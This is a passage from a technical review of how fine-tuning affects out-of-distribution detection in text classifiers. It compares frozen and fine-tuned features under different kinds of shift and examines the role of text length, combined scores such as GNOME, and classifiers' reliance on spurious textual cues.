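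| News categories | unseen news categories | semantic | 93.9% | 47.9% |

(The paper's main table gives 46.7% for the last result, but that row duplicates the one for a different training loss. The 47.9% comes from its epoch-by-epoch results.)

The detector missed almost no SST-2 sentences before fine-tuning but more than half afterwards. For unseen news categories, the frozen features were hardly better than guessing, and fine-tuning halved the error.

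Chen and colleagues found the same reversal on more datasets. They trained for at most five epochs, kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Their FAR95 is the same measure as FPR95 above. The table gives average text lengths in tokens, with familiar text first.

| Trained on | OOD texts | Shift | Lengths | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
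| SST-2 | IMDB | background | 19, 230 | 0.01% | 91.3% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | background | 230, 19 | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Tweets | Wikipedia comments | background | 17, 68 | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Wikipedia comments | Tweets | background | 68, 17 | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| News Category | unseen categories | semantic | 30, 29 | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| AG News | unseen categories | semantic | 23, 21 | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| ROSTD requests | unsupported requests | semantic | 7, 7 | 31.3% | 1.1% |
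| CLINC150 requests | unsupported requests | semantic | 8, 9 | 73.3% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning made detection worse in all four tests of background shift and better in all four tests of semantic shift. The average FAR95 rose from 29.9% to 81.0% under background shift and fell from 70.7% to 33.9% under semantic shift. Nearest-neighbour distance gave almost the same averages, so the result doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption behind Mahalanobis distance.

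Switching to the classifier's own confidence does not solve the problem either. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) from the fine-tuned models missed 88.9% of texts under background shift, more than Mahalanobis distance did.

Fine-tuning also worsened out-of-distribution detection under cross-task shift. It raised FAR95 from 35.8% to 48.8% when Chen and colleagues trained on SST-2 and tested on text from other tasks, and from 0.01% to 15.8% when they trained on 20 Newsgroups. A distance score should therefore be better at detecting news articles given to a film-review classifier if it uses frozen pretrained features.

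The difference between kinds of shift explains why fine-tuned features looked so good in earlier work. Podolskiy and colleagues, for example, obtained their high AUROCs on requests to dialogue systems, where the unfamiliar text differs almost only in intent. Tests on text in a new style or from a new source would have led to a different conclusion.

How much fine-tuning helps under semantic shift also depends on how features are extracted from the frozen model. When Chen and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens in the first and last layers, instead of using a single token's vector, the frozen model's FAR95 under semantic shift fell from 70.7% to 47.5%. Fine-tuned features still did better, but their advantage shrank from 37 percentage points to 14. Under background shift, the averaged frozen features had a FAR95 of 36.0%, still far below the 81.0% for fine-tuned features.

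### How one cluster becomes several

Uppaal and colleagues explain both effects by how texts cluster in feature space. A pretrained model puts texts from one source close together, whatever their class. Fine-tuning splits this domain cluster into one cluster per class, because the head can then separate the classes easily.

They measured this change on IMDB. In the frozen model, the average vectors of positive and negative reviews are only 0.6 degrees apart, while a typical review lies about 6 degrees from the average of its own class, so the two classes form a single cluster. The averages are 87 degrees apart after one epoch of fine-tuning and 130 degrees apart after ten.

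Before fine-tuning, familiar texts form a single tight cluster. A distance score then works well for unfamiliar text from another source, which forms a separate cluster. It doesn't work for unseen news categories, which lie inside the same cluster as the familiar ones. By the paper's measure of separation, unfamiliar news articles are on average only 0.1 degrees farther from the nearest class average than familiar articles are. One epoch of fine-tuning increases this gap to 12 degrees, because articles from unseen categories don't fit neatly into any of the new class clusters.

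Fine-tuning splits the domain cluster into class clusters. According to Uppaal and colleagues, the fine-tuned model only partly fits text from another source into one of these clusters, so the text lands in the space between the clusters most similar to it. For example, a short sentence praising a film would be near the positive IMDB reviews, even though its length and style separated it from them before fine-tuning.

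This account is plausible, but it doesn't fit all of their numbers. With IMDB as the training set, the average gap between SST-2 sentences and familiar reviews grew from 8.4 degrees after the first epoch to 15.8 degrees after the tenth. Yet the detector missed more of the SST-2 sentences, with FPR95 using Mahalanobis distance rising from 25.4% to 61.8% over the same period.

Both results could hold if some SST-2 sentences move far from both class clusters while most move into one. The average gap could then grow even as more sentences pass the threshold. Another possible explanation is that a plain angle ignores the scaling that Mahalanobis distance applies to each direction. The published averages aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but they show that well-separated clusters don't guarantee good detection.

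### When to stop training

Because the damage builds up over training, Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early. For the IMDB classifier, stopping early does not reduce accuracy. The table shows this classifier's results over the course of cross-entropy training, with SST-2 as the unfamiliar text.

| Epochs | Accuracy on IMDB | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, MSP | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
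| 1 | 93.8% | 25.4% | 86.8% | 69.9% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 34.4% | 85.2% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 92.7% | 47.8% | 88.1% | 71.9% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 61.8% | 81.3% | 78.1% |

Nine extra epochs raise accuracy by 0.1 points and the distance score's error by 36 points. The error after five epochs matches the 47.8% that Chen and colleagues report for the same pair of datasets, so the two studies' final results probably differ because of the length of training.

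In this run, accuracy peaked at 94.1% in the ninth epoch, when FPR95 was already 59.6%. A developer who follows the usual practice of keeping the most accurate checkpoint could therefore end up with one of the worst detectors of the run, with no sign of a problem on familiar text.

MSP, by contrast, improved as training continued, though unevenly, and its AUROC ended 8 points higher than after the first epoch. It was still much worse than Mahalanobis distance throughout. The improvement fits poorly with the idea that more fine-tuning makes a classifier's confidence steadily less useful for detecting unfamiliar text. However, AUROC measures only how the texts are ranked, and the probabilities themselves may well have become more extreme, as the cross-entropy argument implies.

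Early stopping is less attractive in other settings. On 20 Newsgroups, with text from the inference dataset RTE as the unfamiliar input, training for one epoch instead of ten lowers the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance from 28.5% to 22.1%, but it also lowers topic accuracy from 85.8% to 79.1%. For the news classifier, stopping after one epoch lowers accuracy from 89.0% to 74.5%, and the detector misses 62.6% of articles from unseen categories instead of 47.9%. An operator would therefore have to know which kind of shift to expect before deciding when to stop training.

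Much of the damage to out-of-distribution detection occurs in the first epoch of fine-tuning, which raises FPR95 from 0.4% to 25.4% in the IMDB test. Training only a head on the frozen network avoids this, but the resulting classifier can be inaccurate. On 20 Newsgroups, such a head reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

### Does fine-tuning erase general properties of a text?

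Chen and colleagues propose that a model learns to represent general properties of a text in pretraining, such as its length and word order, and gradually loses this information when fine-tuned on sentiment. They suggest that the loss occurs because the information helps to identify text from a new source but not to tell praise from complaint.

Chen and colleagues tested this with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's feature vectors to predict some property of the text. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain that property in an easily readable form. They used two standard probing tasks, predicting the length of a sentence and detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, with 100,000 training sentences for each.

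They ran both probes on checkpoints saved while RoBERTa was learning sentiment from SST-2. As training went on, accuracy on SST-2 rose, but accuracy on both probes fell, and so did the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews with Mahalanobis distance. They saw similar trends on the other datasets with background shift.

This is suggestive, but any two quantities that decline during training will be correlated. The loss of length information might cause the loss of detection, or both might be side effects of the reorganisation into class clusters. A better test is to make fine-tuning preserve more of the pretrained features and check whether detection recovers.

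Chen and colleagues tried three such interventions. The first is RecAdam, an optimizer that penalises moving the weights away from their pretrained values. The second gives the head a learning rate ten times higher than the rest of the network, to shorten the period in which the features receive near-random corrections from it. The third trains the head first and then fine-tunes everything, a remedy that follows from Kumar and colleagues' theory of feature distortion. All results are FAR95 with Mahalanobis distance, averaged over the four dataset pairs for each shift.

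| Features | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| RecAdam | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Faster-learning head | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Head first, then everything | 60.3% | 41.6% |

RecAdam, the faster head and head-first training all reduce the error under background shift, as expected from the proposed mechanism. Ordinary fine-tuning adds 51 points to this error; RecAdam removes 3 of them, the faster head 5 and head-first training 21. Head-first training also loses 8 of the 37 points that fine-tuning gains under semantic shift. Its results lie between those of the frozen and fine-tuned models on both shifts, as expected if it changes the pretrained features less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

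The results for RecAdam and the faster head are harder to interpret. The two methods slightly improve detection under both shifts, so some of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning brings no compensating benefit. Their effect under background shift is very small, so either they preserve little of the relevant information or that information matters less than Chen and colleagues think. Running the two probes on the regularised models would help to decide between these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report only detection results for those models.

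The experiments show, about as firmly as experiments on one model can, that fine-tuning causes these distance scores to get worse under background shift, since nothing else changed. There is moderate support, mostly from the head-first result, for the claim that fine-tuning does this by erasing information about length, word order and similar properties.

A poor distance score doesn't prove that the network has lost all the information. Both studies took their fine-tuned features from the end of the network. *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) reports that OOD texts differed from familiar texts from the first layer onwards and sometimes became more like them in deeper layers. The second layer separated the two groups best for every combination of datasets, and its lowest AUROC was about 85%.

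### How much of this is text length?

The most striking results for frozen features come from SST-2 and IMDB, whose texts differ so much in length that a word count would separate most of them. Near-perfect detection on this pair may reflect little more than length, and one of the two probes that lost accuracy during fine-tuning tested for length.

Text length confounds the whole comparison between background shift and semantic shift. In Chen and colleagues' data, the texts in one dataset are at least four times as long as those in the other in every test of background shift, while the lengths differ by at most two tokens in every test of semantic shift. A frozen model whose only useful information was text length would detect background shift well and semantic shift badly, which is roughly what happened. Among the background-shift tests, frozen features also did better where the length ratio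 was larger. They missed at most 1.5% of unfamiliar texts in the film-review tests, where the ratio is twelve, but 44% and 74% in the tests with tweets and Wikipedia comments, where it is four.

Cross-task shift shows the same pattern. Chen and colleagues compared newsgroup posts, which average 289 tokens, with texts that were all far shorter, and frozen features missed 0.01% of the shorter texts. For a model trained on SST-2, where texts average 19 tokens, most of the unfamiliar datasets were much closer in length, averaging between 10 and 48 tokens, and frozen features missed 35.8% of the unfamiliar texts.

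Two results show that length can't be the whole explanation. In ROSTD, supported and unsupported requests both average 7 tokens, but frozen features separate them with an AUROC of 95.2%. In the other, Uppaal and colleagues trained on newsgroup posts and used IMDB reviews, which have a similar average length, as one of the unfamiliar datasets. The model received at most 256 tokens of any text. Detection with frozen features still missed only 1.2% of the reviews, compared with 20.6% after fine-tuning.

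This is the best evidence in either study that fine-tuning destroys more than information about text length. It isn't a proper control for length, because a few very long posts can raise the newsgroup average well above the length of a typical post. The evidence for the benefit under semantic shift is less affected by this problem, because the texts compared there are nearly equal in length.

A proper control compares only texts of similar length. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) did this with frozen features from small language models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B. It sorted texts into bins by number of tokens and drew equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar texts from each bin. In one test, the familiar texts were ordinary text messages and the unfamiliar ones were spam, a difference closest to a semantic shift.

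The effect of matching depended heavily on the score. One score, based on how widely a text's token vectors spread and how far they drift between layers, had an AUROC of 91.9% on the full set of messages but 53.0% after matching, so nearly all of its apparent success came from length. The AUROC of a second score, a Mahalanobis distance over nine summary features describing how the vectors change from layer to layer, went from 82.8% to 84.8%. Matching left only about 30% of the usable messages for this second score, so the small rise means little, but the AUROC clearly did not drop sharply.

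Saghir didn't test fine-tuned models, and neither of these scores is the one that Uppaal, Chen and their respective colleagues used. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the 0.4% on IMDB and SST-2 would remain after matching. It does show that the length problem occurs with frozen features and that a distance score needn't depend on length.

Saghir also found that distance can mislead even when the features are informative. The experiment treated ordinary tweets as the familiar class and hateful tweets as the unfamiliar one. On length-matched tweets, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 64.4%, while Mahalanobis distance on the same nine features scored 44.4%, worse than guessing. The hateful tweets' average was farther from the familiar centre, but the tweets were packed more tightly around that average, so many of them had smaller distances than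 ordinary tweets did.

### Adapting the model without class labels

If the split into class clusters causes the harm, training that ignores the classes should do less damage. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested such training with BERT in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. They first built a Mahalanobis detector on frozen features, then adapted the model in two ways that needed no class labels. One continued the pretraining task of filling in missing words on the in-distribution text. The other trained the model to distinguish the in-distribution text from an auxiliary dataset.

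Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, reproduce those results next to their own. In the table, CLINC150 tests detection of unsupported requests (semantic shift), and SST tests distinguishing film reviews from text in other corpora (cross-task shift). All values are AUROCs computed using a form of Mahalanobis distance.

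| Model | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT (Xu and colleagues) | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| BERT, more missing-word training | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| BERT, trained against auxiliary text | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| BERT, both | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| Frozen BERT (Barkley and colleagues) | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| Frozen Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Frozen Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7% | 93.4% |
| Frozen Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3% | 95.1% |

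Neither form of adaptation made detection worse on either dataset, so changing a pretrained model's weights does not in itself harm detection. But the larger gains came from training against auxiliary text, which directly teaches the model to recognise text from other sources. Training the model to predict missing words changed very little on its own.

Missing-word training on the task's texts also gives no lasting protection, apparently because learning the classes afterward harms detection. Uppaal and colleagues gave RoBERTa three epochs of this training before it learned the classes. With IMDB as the training set, its FPR95 on SST-2 was 68.3%, slightly worse than the 61.8% from ordinary fine-tuning.

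Barkley and colleagues also found that a larger frozen model can make up for some of the weakness under semantic shift. On CLINC150, AUROC rises steadily with the size of Qwen3, whereas the frozen features of RoBERTa-large did worse than those of RoBERTa-base. SST shows no such trend, and BERT, the smallest model in the table, beats all three Qwen3 models when its token vectors are averaged in the same way.

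They conclude that detectors on strong frozen models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. For text, their table doesn't quite support this, because none of the fine-tuned models in it were trained on class labels. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on the labelled intents of CLINC150 and reached an AUROC of 97.6% with Mahalanobis distance. That is 7 points higher than the best frozen Qwen3 model, which has more than 30 times as many parameters, though the set-ups differ somewhat.

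### Using frozen and fine-tuned features together

An operator rarely knows in advance which kind of unfamiliar text will arrive. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two distances in a score called GNOME. They compute one Mahalanobis distance from the frozen model, $D_{\text{pre}}$, and one from the fine-tuned model, $D_{\text{ft}}$. They then put both on a common scale and take the average:

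$$\mathrm{GNOME}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{D_{\text{pre}}(x)-\mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{D_{\text{ft}}(x)-\mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right).$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on familiar validation texts, so the method needs no OOD examples. A higher value means a less familiar text.

The rescaling matters because the two distances can have very different ranges. Suppose familiar texts have frozen distances that average 700, with a standard deviation of 20, and fine-tuned distances that average 800, with a standard deviation of 200. A text in an unusual style might have distances of 780 and 800. The first is 4 standard deviations above average and the second is exactly average, so its GNOME score is 2, compared with 0 for a typical familiar text. Averaging the raw distances would give 790 instead of the usual 750, a difference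 too small to stand out from the normal variation in the fine-tuned distance.

The table compares the average FAR95 of each score. The cross-task column averages the tests with SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups as the training set.

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift | Cross-task shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 29.9% | 70.7% | 17.9% |
| Fine-tuned features | 81.0% | 33.9% | 32.3% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | 13.0% |
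| GNOME without rescaling | 44.0% | 33.3% | 20.5% |

GNOME performs nearly as well as the better of the two feature sets under background and semantic shift, and beats both under cross-task shift, where the source and the meaning change together. Merging the feature vectors themselves, by joining or averaging them, performs much worse under semantic shift.

GNOME runs two networks on every text, but the extra computation doesn't explain its gain. Chen and colleagues also tested an ensemble of five fine-tuned models, which uses even more computation. Its FAR95 under background shift stayed at 80.6%, because combining fine-tuned models can't restore what they all lost in fine-tuning. Adding a contrastive loss to fine-tuning helps a single model, but its average error over the eight tests was still 8 points higher than GNOME's.

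GNOME performed poorly in some tests, which the averages don't show. It missed 85.9% of tweets when the familiar texts were Wikipedia comments, and about 64% of articles from unseen news categories in both news datasets. Even the frozen features missed most of the tweets, and both sets of features missed most of the articles from unseen categories, so a combined score had little useful information to draw on.

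## Tests of reliance on spurious textual cues

Fine-tuning can make a classifier overconfident by teaching it spurious cues, as well as by erasing some of what it had already learned. A spurious cue is a textual feature that predicts the label in the training set but not in the task itself. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of the name "Spielberg", which correlates with positive film reviews although it expresses no opinion.

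The explanation that spurious cues cause overconfidence depends on four claims: labelled datasets contain such cues, fine-tuned classifiers use them, some unfamiliar texts contain the same cues, and classifiers are confident about those texts regardless of what else the texts contain.

Suppose "Spielberg" adds 3 to the film classifier's logit gap in favour of "positive". A news article about the finances of Spielberg's studio, with no other text that affects the classifier, gets a confidence of 95%. A genuine review with mild praise and a gap of 2 gets only 88%, so MSP ranks the article as more familiar than the review. An article about interest rates, with no cue and no opinion, has a gap of 0 and a confidence of 50%, so MSP flags it easily. Cues therefore harm detection when they appear in unfamiliar text, but can help when they appear only in genuine reviews, because they then raise confidence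 only on the reviews.

Hendrycks and colleagues expected OOD text to lack the training set's cues, and gave this as a reason to doubt that pretrained transformers would be robust. They did not test whether cues cause poor detection. In the example above, a missing cue might make the classifier somewhat less accurate on new reviews, but it would also make unfamiliar text easier for MSP to flag.

### Cues in labelled datasets

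The best evidence comes from the inference datasets SNLI and MNLI. To build them, crowd workers read a sentence, the premise, and wrote one hypothesis that must be true given the premise (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that can't be (contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, so without spurious cues in the hypotheses, the classifier could do little better than always choosing the most common label, which would give an accuracy of 34.3% on SNLI and 35.4% on MNLI. The classifier reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI.

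The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote contradictions by adding a negation, or by writing that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts any activity. The word "cat" is associated with contradiction, probably because so many premises describe dogs. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones such as "animals" and "outdoors", both of which appeared in the example in SNLI's instructions. Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues.

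SNLI and MNLI therefore do contain cues, though not all of the 67% comes from spurious features. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" does follow from "dog". It is also unclear how far the result extends to other tasks. Film critics and journalists don't write to fit a label, so sentiment and topic datasets don't necessarily have cues of this kind, though they can have others, such as a director's name.

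### Fine-tuned classifiers use the cues

A dataset can contain cues that a good classifier ignores. To test for reliance on such cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into easy examples, which a classifier given only the hypothesis got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, a small LSTM-based model without a pretrained network, was right on 92.6% of the easy examples and 71.3% of the hard ones. ESIM clearly used the premise too, or it would have done much worse on the hard examples.

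In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested a pretrained transformer on examples where a cue leads to the wrong answer. In MNLI, a hypothesis made up only of words from the premise usually follows from it. 2,158 training examples fit this pattern and 261 contradict it. All 30,000 sentence pairs in their HANS test set have this overlap, but in half of them the hypothesis doesn't follow. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor".

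BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, was right on 84% of the MNLI test set. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, it was right at least 95% of the time. Where the hypothesis doesn't follow, it was right on only 16%, 4% and 16% of examples for the three types of overlap, compared with 50% for guessing. ESIM and a bag-of-words model did worse, with at most 3% on each type. BERT failed on every example that swapped the subject and object.

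BERT's reliance on the cue came largely from its training data. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to MNLI, BERT got essentially every HANS example right. The original data contained little evidence against the cue. Only 261 examples contradict it, and 133 of those have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can account for them by learning a second cue.

These results show that fine-tuned classifiers use spurious cues, at least for natural language inference. But HANS measures accuracy on pairs that all have a correct answer, so it can't show whether the same cues make a classifier confident about text from another task.

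A model can rely on spurious cues and still have low calibration error on familiar text, because the cues usually give the right answer there. *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) reports that better-calibrated models rely more on cues. The study compared five fine-tuned models on eight datasets and counted a prediction as cue-driven when the words that influenced it most were also among those most associated with its label. This definition counts "awesome" as a cue in a positive review, although the word is a good reason for the label. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile with the claim or with other work. On a question-classification dataset, BERT had both the most cue-driven predictions and by far the worst calibration. Its ECE on SST-2 was 44%, while Dan and Roth measured 8%. The study is weak evidence for a link between calibration and reliance on spurious cues.

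### High confidence in text that makes no sense

If a cue is enough to make a classifier highly confident, the classifier should stay confident when most of the other text is removed. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. On SNLI, they shortened only the hypothesis, to an average of 1.5 words. Confidence fell only slightly overall. In one example, the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing", and the model still predicted a contradiction with 71% confidence, down from 98%. People labeled the shortened entailment examples correctly 28% of the time, compared with 76% for the originals.

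This procedure searches for short inputs that preserve the prediction, so it finds the worst cases and does not measure how often ordinary unfamiliar text would cause the same problem. The SNLI model was also an LSTM with pretrained word vectors rather than a fine-tuned transformer.

When Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened examples to a model with a different architecture, it made the same prediction 81% of the time. This suggests that the remaining words reflect an association in the dataset rather than a quirk of one network. However, Feng and colleagues attribute the confidence on shortened examples mainly to the usual training loss, which never teaches a model to be uncertain. They also found similar behaviour at every stage of training in a model that answers questions about a passage, so the slow growth of confidence late in training can't be the whole cause.

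Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, ran a similar test on RoBERTa-base. They made text meaningless in nine ways, such as shuffling the words, sorting them alphabetically, or replacing the least important half of them with random words. Crowd workers judged most of the altered texts incomprehensible. This novelty differs from background, semantic or cross-task shift because the words often come from a familiar text but no longer form a sentence.

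| Task | Confidence, real text | Confidence, meaningless text | Same label after shuffling | Meaningless texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 98.3% | 94.6% | 79.4% | 58.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 98.4% | 92.5% | 81.1% | 54.7% |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 98.9% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 29.2% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 98.4% | 97.8% | 80.4% | 36.8% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 99.8% | 99.1% | 84.8% | 35.8% |

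The last column uses MSP with a threshold tuned on separate data. This method failed to reject nearly two thirds of the meaningless film-review sentences, even though it lowered accuracy on genuine ones from 94.0% to 90.4%, counting rejections as errors. The network can distinguish the two. When Gupta and colleagues trained it with "invalid" as an extra class, it identified 96% of the meaningless sentences and correctly classified 92.8% of the genuine ones.

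A different training loss improved calibration, cutting the expected calibration error (ECE) on MNLI from 11% to 5%, but the model still kept its original label on about 80% of the reordered examples, compared with 82% before.

Fine-tuned transformers can classify nonsensical text with near certainty, but it is less clear whether spurious cues are the reason. Gupta and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and support it by training models only on shuffled text. On SST-2, such a model classified 92.0% of normal sentences correctly, only about 2 points below one trained on normal sentences. But a shuffled review still contains words like "awful" or "delightful", which are legitimate evidence of sentiment. Ignoring word order is a different fault from relying on a spurious cue such as a director's name.

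One of the nine transformations tests reliance on cues more directly. For each label, Gupta and colleagues trained a small translation system only on examples with that label, so it produced mostly broken sentences made of the label's typical phrases. RoBERTa kept its original label on 65.6% of these for SNLI and 57.0% for MNLI, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The hypothesis-only classifier also did better on SNLI, as expected if RoBERTa relies on such cues. Both figures for RoBERTa are well below those for shuffling, so label-specific phrases probably explain only part of the behaviour.

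### Unfamiliar inputs with and without the cue

A direct test would vary the strength of a cue in the training set and measure its effect on detection. Ming, Yin and Li did this with images in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021). They trained a classifier to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and varied how often each appeared against its usual background. The background carries no information about the bird when the two match 50% of the time, but is a strong cue when they match 90% of the time. The unfamiliar images were scenes of land or water without the birds, which contain the cue, and images from three unrelated datasets, which don't. The table gives the energy score's FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images it misses.

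| Birds on their usual background | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes (cue present) | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Unrelated images (cue absent) | 19.2% | 37.4% | 51.3% |

A stronger cue made detection worse for both kinds of image. The classifier also labelled 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 81% of the land scenes as landbirds, which is good evidence that the background drove its predictions.

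Yet two results in the table don't fit the simple explanation. First, the detector already missed 60% of the scenes even when the background did not help predict the label, probably because lakes and forests were familiar from the training images. The stronger cue added about 15 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 12 to 13 points between runs. Second, the miss rate rose more, by 32 points, for images without the cue, which should have become easier to detect if cues only raised confidence where they occurred. Learning a cue apparently changed the classifier more broadly.

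The choice of score mattered far more for images without the cue. At the 70% match rate, MSP missed 47.5% of the unrelated images, while Mahalanobis distance missed 0.8%. On the land and water scenes, MSP missed 74.7% and Mahalanobis distance missed 69.4%. The features evidently still distinguished house numbers from birds, but a lake with no bird in it remained close to the training images.

The same could happen with text. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that spurious correlations cause unrelated words to cluster together in a model's feature space. If fine-tuning moves "Spielberg" close to words of praise, an article about Spielberg's studio may move closer to the positive reviews, and a distance score on fine-tuned features could fail to flag it as out-of-distribution.

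Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, built text datasets suited to such a test. In restaurant reviews, for example, they inserted "honestly" into every five-star review, no one-star reviews and a share of the others that rose with the rating. A setting controls the strength of this association. They then tested classifiers on reviews with the association reversed. This experiment measures wrong labels under a background shift but does not provide detection scores. An equivalent of the bird experiment would give the same classifiers news articles with and without "honestly" and compare the MSP on the two sets.

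Zhou and colleagues also found that a classifier can use a whole category of words as a cue. They added a sentence to each review saying that it was written in a certain country or city, with countries more common in favourable reviews. The test reviews used only place names absent from the fine-tuning data. BERT's macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, still fell from 65% to 32% when they reversed the association. The classifier had learned to treat countries in general as a sign of a favourable review, presumably because pretraining gives their names similar features. A classifier could therefore apply a spurious cue to unfamiliar text that contains none of the cue words from its fine-tuning data.

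### Do larger models rely on cues more?

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) report in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that pretraining helps a classifier resist some cues. They tested models on HANS and on PAWS, a set of question pairs whose shared words wrongly suggest that they mean the same thing. The table combines their accuracies with Gupta and colleagues' results on meaningless MNLI text, where a lower number is better.

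| Model | HANS accuracy | PAWS accuracy | Label kept on meaningless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM (no pretrained network) | 49.1% | 38.9% | 73.5% |
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 36.1% | 67.1% |
| BERT-large | 71.4% | 40.1% | 69.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 74.1% | 42.6% | 71.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.1% | 39.5% | 73.5% |

On HANS, the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa do better than the base versions, and every pretrained model does better than ESIM. RoBERTa's larger pretraining corpus also seems to help, since RoBERTa-base is 12 points more accurate than BERT-base. On PAWS, model size has no clear effect, and every model does worse than guessing.

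On meaningless text, each large version keeps its label slightly more often than the base version, and the four pretrained models rank in exactly the reverse of their order on HANS. Resisting a misleading cue and being sensitive to broken text are evidently different abilities, so progress on HANS is not evidence that a model will recognise text it should reject.

Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement on HANS to pretrained models learning from the few training examples that contradict the cue. Only 727 of MNLI's 393,000 training examples have a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. When Tu and colleagues removed the examples that contradicted the cue most strongly, up to 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models fell to about chance on HANS, the same as models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not hurt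 performance. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest, but larger models also needed counterexamples.

PAWS seems to require more counterexamples than HANS. Its sentences are longer and more complex, and the training set for its task has only 247 comparable counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on nearly 12,000 examples from each test set, they all quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching about 90% on PAWS.

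Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy levelled off after about three epochs on MNLI but kept rising until around the tenth on HANS. This makes it harder to explain poor detection in general by reliance on cues. In Uppaal and colleagues' IMDB experiment, longer training made Mahalanobis distance much worse at flagging film reviews from another source. If more training weakens a classifier's reliance on cues, cues are unlikely to have caused that decline, and the loss of pretrained features is a better explanation. MSP improved somewhat over the same training run, as the cue explanation would predict, but the HANS and IMDB experiments used different tasks.

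Among newer models, size has no consistent effect. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on data with their strongest cues. Across twelve combinations of dataset and cue, reversing the association lowered macro F1 by an average of about 33 points for BERT, 11 for Llama 2 7B, 16 for Llama 2 13B and 15 for Llama 3 8B. The Llama models were much more resistant than BERT, but they differ from it in pretraining and design as well as size. The gap between the two Llama 2 models comes mostly from one test, "honestly" in restaurant reviews, where the larger model lost 56 points and the smaller one 4. Without that test, the larger model's average loss is 13 points and the smaller one's is 12.

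Two studies of fine-tuned chat models also found no clear trend:

- *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which share the same fine-tuning examples. All three learned accidental associations from those examples, such as a particular style of answer whenever a request contained "Write a Python function". The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no obvious pattern with size.
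- *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) varied how many training examples contained a planted cue. On one instruction-following task, with training on preferred and rejected answers, raising the share from 10% to 90% cost the model with 70 billion parameters 4.2 points of accuracy, the one with 8 billion 3.2 points and the one with 3 billion 1.6 points. The largest was still the most accurate. With another training method and 90% of examples containing the cue, the smallest was the most accurate.

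*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) reports that larger models are more prone to use spurious cues, but it tested models with prompts, so fine-tuning on a task's labels can't be the cause. None of these comparisons measures whether a model detects unfamiliar text. They give little support to the idea that large fine-tuned models detect such text poorly because they rely more on cues.

### A simple feature that generalizes

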